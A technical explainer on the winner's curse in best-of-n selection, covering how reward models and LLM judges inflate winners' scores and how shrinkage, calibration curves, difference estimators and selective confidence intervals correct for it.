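*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies decisions such as which treatment to give a patient, where one model makes the decision and another predicts its result. It shows that the predictions can overstate the results even when the two models share no data and each has unlimited data.

In their example, a treatment can take any strength t from 0 to 1. Suppose its benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 10 at t = 0.99, then falls steeply to 0 at t = 1. Both models are misspecified because they assume that the benefit is proportional to t, and no straight line can represent the fall.

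- With unlimited data spread evenly over t, the best-fitting line has a slope of 9.95. Its typical error is only about 0.6, so it looks accurate.
- The first model chooses t = 1, where its prediction is highest.
- The second model, trained on separate data, arrives at the same line and predicts a benefit of 9.95.
- The true benefit is zero.

Sample splitting works against random noise because the noise differs between samples. Here the error comes from the form of the model, so a model fitted to a new sample repeats it. The expected overstatement is the evaluating model's average error on the chosen decisions, and the selecting model chooses decisions whose value both models overestimate.

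Gao and colleagues imagined a reward model that keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. If a held-out model has learned the same rule from separate data, it will also give high scores to the overlong answers that best-of-n finds.

More flexible models can still share errors. They need regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards a default value where data are scarce. Two models trained on separate samples can both overrate a rare kind of bad answer because neither sample contains enough examples to move the predictions far from the default.

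Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, a problem for which published studies reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard evaluation method reported a gain of about 60%. The method would therefore have reported gains of the published size whether or not they were real, although this does not prove that the published gains were false.

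### When agreement reflects quality

A high correlation between two evaluators' scores does not by itself prove that they share errors, since accurate evaluators agree too. If their errors have equal variance, the correlation between their scores for unselected answers to a prompt is

(s² + ρσ²)/(s² + σ²).

A score correlation of 0.75 can come from a reliability of 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, in which case the second evaluator repeats half of the inflation. The same correlation can also come from a reliability of 0.75 and no shared error, in which case the second evaluator repeats none of the inflation.

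Goel and colleagues found that the grades judges gave to other models correlated at 0.84, on average, with the models' similarity to the judge. But similar models were often also more accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Independent judges can also make errors together because some items are hard for all of them. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement between human annotators. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured by annotator disagreement explains little of the original correlation. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each pair as measured by the open-weight judges. The correlation between frontier judges barely changed on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of safety comparisons.

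Errors in the reference labels are harder to rule out. Suppose two judges are each right on 95% of pairs, with independent errors, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually contradict a wrong label, and the evaluator will count this as a shared mistake. Each judge's measured accuracy is then 91%, and their measured error correlation is 0.40, although the true correlation is zero. A single outside measure causes the same distortion. The effect is largest for accurate judges, so it may explain part of the high correlation among frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their estimate for the open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time.

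Even a real excess of agreement can have several causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. It lists overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data cannot separate them. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, estimates the probability that a label is correct together with the probability that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive.

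When answers can be verified, comparing two evaluators' scores on only the incorrect answers to the same prompt is a more direct way to tell whether the evaluators agree because they share errors or because they both track quality. If quality means correctness, these answers are all equally bad, so any correlation between the scores must come from shared error.

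## Correcting the selecting model's score

An evaluator can also keep the winning score and estimate how much of it is error. The evaluator then doesn't have to score the winner again, but must know how the selecting model's scores relate to true quality.

### Replacing the score with expected quality

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which has three steps in best-of-n.

- The evaluator describes how true quality varies among the answers the language model could write. This is the prior distribution.
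- The evaluator describes how far scores typically fall from true quality.
- Bayes' rule combines the two into the average quality of answers with a given score. This posterior mean replaces the score, both for choosing the winner and for reporting its quality.

If quality and errors are normal, the corrected score is

μ + reliability × (r − μ),

where r is the original score and μ is the average quality of the language model's answers to the prompt. In the usual example with n = 16, μ is 0 and the reliability is 0.5, so a winning score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, the winner's average true quality. Scores corrected in this way are calibrated, so the inflation vanishes for every n.

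The correction changes the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answer A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3, and answer B scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B wins. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, on average, choosing by corrected scores gives results at least as good as choosing by the original ones.

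### What a wrong reliability does

The table shows the error that different assumed reliabilities leave when the true reliability is 0.5.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected score, n = 16 | Error, n = 16 | Error, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | +0.75 | +0.99 |
| 1.0 (no correction) | 2.50 | +1.25 | +1.66 |

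Here any assumed reliability between 0 and 1 gives a smaller error than no correction. An accurate reward model leaves less room for error in the assumed value. If its true reliability is 0.9, assuming a value below 0.8 gives a larger error than leaving the score uncorrected.

Evaluators who know little about true quality tend to choose a wide prior, which makes the correction too small. In the example, assuming that quality has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 implies a reliability of 0.8 and leaves an inflation of 0.75.

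Ben-Haim objects that decision makers may have no way of knowing the distributions that Bayes' rule requires. A company choosing between three investments may have little data for estimating them. The objection is weaker for best-of-n because the language model can write thousands of answers, and people can rate some of them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar corrections for online experiments, with priors estimated from data.

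The correction does not need many ratings if the normal model holds. Suppose people rate five unselected answers to each of 100 prompts, and the noise in their ratings has a variance of 1, equal to the variance of true quality within a prompt. The estimated reliability then has a standard error of about 0.04, which adds a standard error of about 0.11 to the corrected score at n = 16.

The correction also needs μ, which differs between prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang avoid this problem by working with differences, which are enough to compare the winner with an unselected answer. They prove that the winner's expected lead in quality over the average candidate is the reliability times its lead in score, even if the scorer makes the same error on every candidate. If the reliability is 0.5, 16 candidates average 4.0 and the winner scores 6.5, its expected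 lead in quality is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

To report quality on an absolute scale, the evaluator still has to estimate the average quality for each prompt. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which pulls the scores towards a weighted average of the overall mean and the mean of the candidates' own scores.

### Fitting a calibration curve

If the relation between score and quality is not a straight line, the evaluator can estimate it directly from labelled answers.

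- The language model writes ordinary answers to many prompts, using the same settings as in best-of-n.
- The selecting model scores them, and people rate them.
- The evaluator fits a curve of average rating against score, reads off the value for each winner's score, and averages these values over prompts.

A curve fitted on unselected answers is also valid for winners if the candidates come from the same distribution. An answer that scores 2.5 has the same expected quality whether it won or not, because the losing scores add no information about its quality. Like the reliability, the curve has to describe differences between answers to the same prompt.

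The rated answers need to cover high scores well. An earlier example had three possible answers: A (quality 0.9, score 0.62), B (quality 0.6, score 0.48) and C (quality 0.4, score 0.64), with C making up only 2% of answers. A set of 50 rated answers has a 36% chance of containing no C. Without a C, the evaluator would probably assume that a score of 0.64 means a quality of about 0.9, and would report 0.90 for best-of-64 when the true figure is 0.54.

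A curve that never decreases would also fail in this example, even with unlimited data. Because C scores higher than A but is worse, the curve would have to give both the same value, 0.88. Evaluators often assume that the curve never decreases because this reduces noise, but the assumption rules out the pattern that makes best-of-n harmful, in which higher-scoring outputs are worse.

The evaluator can solve much of the coverage problem by using scores to choose which answers people rate. Scoring takes little compute, so the evaluator can score 10,000 ordinary answers, divide them into ten bands by score, and have people rate 50 from each band. This does not bias the curve, because the curve gives the average quality at each score, which does not depend on how many answers with that score people rate. Choosing answers by anything else related to quality, such as length, could bias it.

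### Why an average offset does not transfer

A simpler correction is to measure the average difference between score and rating, then subtract it from every score. In the usual example this difference is zero for unselected answers, so the winner's score stays at 2.50.

An offset measured on winners is correct only for the n used to measure it. The offset for best-of-16 is 1.25. Subtracting it from best-of-4 scores makes them 0.52 too low, and subtracting it from best-of-64 scores leaves them 0.41 too high.

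The offset is also wrong for particular prompts at n = 16. Winners that score 1.5 are overrated by 0.75 on average, while those that score 3.5 are overrated by 1.75. If the evaluator reports only the prompts with high winning scores, the offset will be too small. The calibration curve remains correct because its correction depends on the score.

### Correcting a second evaluator's score

Shrinking a held-out model's scores by a factor fitted to unselected answers understates the winner's quality, and this can happen even if the held-out model shares errors with the selecting model. Suppose the two models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Unselected answers with a given held-out score then have an average quality of half that score. At n = 16, the held-out model gives the winner an average score of 1.87, so halving it gives an estimated quality of 0.94, well below the true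 average of 1.25.

A calibration curve for the second evaluator is inaccurate for winners because it ignores their selecting scores, which also help predict quality. Among answers that the second evaluator scores 1.87, winners tend to have much higher selecting scores than ordinary answers, and so tend to be better.

One solution is to fit the correction on unselected answers using both scores. In this example, average quality is 2/7 of the sum of the two scores, so the corrected estimate is (2/7) × (2.50 + 1.87) = 1.25. The fitted weights account for the shared error, so the evaluator does not have to estimate it separately. As with a single curve, the ratings must cover answers with high selecting scores.

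The other solution is to fit the correction to human ratings of the selected outputs. This correction needs only the second evaluator's score, but it must be refitted for each n.

### Combining many automatic scores with a few human ratings

People can rate only some of the winners, while a judge or reward model can score all of them. The evaluator can combine the two by using the human ratings to measure the average error of the automatic scores. The basic estimate is

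average automatic score of all winners − average of (automatic score − human rating) on the rated winners.

For example, suppose a judge scores 2,000 winners from 0 to 10 and people rate a random 200 of them.

- The judge's average over all 2,000 winners is 7.8.
- On the 200 rated winners, the judge averages 7.9 and people average 6.5. The judge is therefore 1.4 too high.
- The combined estimate is 7.8 − 1.4 = 6.4.

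Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call a version of it prediction-powered inference. Because the evaluator measures the judge's error on a random sample of winners, the estimate is unbiased relative to human ratings even if the judge shares the selecting model's errors. The selecting model's own inflated score can even be used as the automatic score. Any mistakes the human raters make remain in the estimate.

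The gain in precision depends on how well the automatic scores predict the ratings. If they predict poorly, the basic estimate can be less precise than the human ratings alone. A weight λ prevents this:

average human rating + λ × (average automatic score of all winners − average automatic score of the rated winners).

The best λ is the slope of human rating on automatic score among the winners. With λ = 0.7, the estimate above would be 6.5 + 0.7 × (7.8 − 7.9) = 6.43. The next table assumes that the ratings and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 2, so the mean of the 200 human ratings alone has a standard error of 0.141.

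| Correlation between judge and people | Standard error, basic | Standard error, best λ | Human ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.124 | 258 |
| 0.7 | 0.113 | 0.106 | 358 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 738 |

If the automatic scores and human ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 automatic scores add only as much information as 58 more human ratings. This correlation is measured across the winning outputs of different prompts rather than across candidates for a single prompt. A judge whose scores mainly reflect how easy the prompt is will therefore be more useful for this correction than for selection.

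Estimating λ from the same 200 ratings adds only a small bias. But if the evaluator also trains the judge on those ratings, the judge will look more accurate on them than on the other 1,800 winners, and the correction will be too small. The evaluator can avoid this by training the judge on half of the ratings, measuring its error on the other half, then swapping the halves.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the same idea in research on treatment decisions. Its doubly robust estimation combines a model's predictions with observed outcomes, weighting each outcome in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. For best-of-n, this means some winners can have a higher chance of being rated by humans than others. If a winner had a 5% chance of being rated, the difference between its human and automatic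 scores counts twenty times.

Similar weights make it possible to reuse ratings of randomly chosen candidates, but this is wasteful. If people have rated one random candidate out of 16 for each of 2,000 prompts, only about 125 of the rated candidates will be winners. Rating the winner for each prompt instead gives far more information from the same number of ratings.

Researchers often evaluate policies without using observed outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade, and all but two relied on a model's predictions to evaluate the chosen policy.

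### Confidence intervals for a selected winner

Choosing the best of several evaluation results reintroduces the optimizer's curse, even if every result comes from new human ratings. Suppose a team uses each of 16 reward models to select answers, has people rate those answers, and reports the highest average rating. If all 16 models are equally good and their average ratings have independent normal errors, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the highest average contains the true value only 67% of the time.

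The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the 16 intervals an error rate of 5%/16. All 16 intervals are then correct together at least 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is correct at least that often. This interval is wider than necessary when most of the options are clearly worse than the winner.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a "zoom correction" that adapts to the number of serious competitors.

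- Consider one possible set of true averages. Each measured average may miss its true value by up to r, or by half the option's true distance behind the best, whichever is larger.
- Find the smallest r for which the chance of any larger miss is at most 5%. Options far behind the best have such a wide allowance that they use up almost none of this 5%.
- Repeat this for every possible set of true averages. The confidence interval covers the winner's values in all the sets that are consistent with the measurements.

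Checking every set is impossible, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that checking one worst-case set is enough for each possible value of the winner. The table shows the results of their formulas for a winner with a measured average of 80 out of 100, when every option has normal errors with a standard error of 2.

| Method and competitors | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 76.1 | 83.9 |
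| Bonferroni | 74.1 | 85.9 |
| Zoom, one competitor at 79 and fourteen at 60 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Zoom, one competitor at 79 and fourteen at 50 | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Zoom, all fifteen competitors at 50 | 76.1 | 83.9 |

The interval in the third row extends further below 80 than above it. If the winner's true average is low, more of its competitors could be nearly as good, so the method has to allow for errors in more of them. This version does not require independent errors, which matters because the 16 reward models would normally select answers to the same prompts.

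Other methods calculate an interval from the distribution of the winner's result given that it won. Zrnic and Fithian point out that such intervals are often very wide when several options are close, and cite a proof that one standard version has infinite expected length. Some methods get better intervals by adding random noise to the selection. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) finds that randomised methods have the lowest error rates when the true values are near zero. But randomising the selection in best-of-n would sometimes give the user a worse answer.

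For a single prompt, the options could instead be the n candidates, each scored by averaging a judge's scores over several calls. The interval would then cover the judge's long-run average score for the winner, not the winner's true quality. An ordinary reward model gives the same score on every call, so the interval would shrink to a single point at the inflated score.

### A measured test in prompt optimisation

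Hu and Tang compared shrinkage with new evaluations in prompt optimisation. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of the instructions for a task, scored them on a set of test items, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The scores are noisy because the set is small. Adding items reduces this noise, but a reward model's fixed error can't be reduced so simply. Hu and Tang measured the actual accuracy on another 600 items not used for selection.

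In four combinations of model and task, the final instructions' average score on the selection items exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scores from GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, were also inflated. When it started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25.0 points on both tasks tested, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

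Hu and Tang estimated the reliability from the selection scores alone. They measured the variation in the candidates' scores, used the item-by-item results to calculate how much of it was noise, and attributed the rest to real differences. Shrinking the winners' measured advantages by this reliability brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out average. With 16 items, the unshrunk average was 5.0 points off. An ordinary reward model gives only one score per answer, so estimating its reliability requires labelled answers.

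Shrinkage was less accurate for individual runs that used the same 16 items in every round. The table shows the error in the estimated gain from the first to the final instructions, over 151 runs with an average true gain of 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate based on | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 selection items | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The 16 selection items, with shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
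| 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The average error after shrinkage is small only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. They range from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. Shrinkage removed too much on a question-classification task where the early gains were large and real. It removed too little on the other tasks, where reusing the same items led to an error that all the candidates shared and that therefore doesn't show up in the differences between them.

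Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used for selection. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average gain.

For a single run, the selection score can be more accurate than an unbiased check if it uses enough items. With 256 selection items, its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a check on 64 unused items. But the selection score was still 1.8 points too high on average, and averaging over runs does not reduce that bias. If errors are independent between runs, averaging the scores on unused items is more accurate when there are more than about eight runs.
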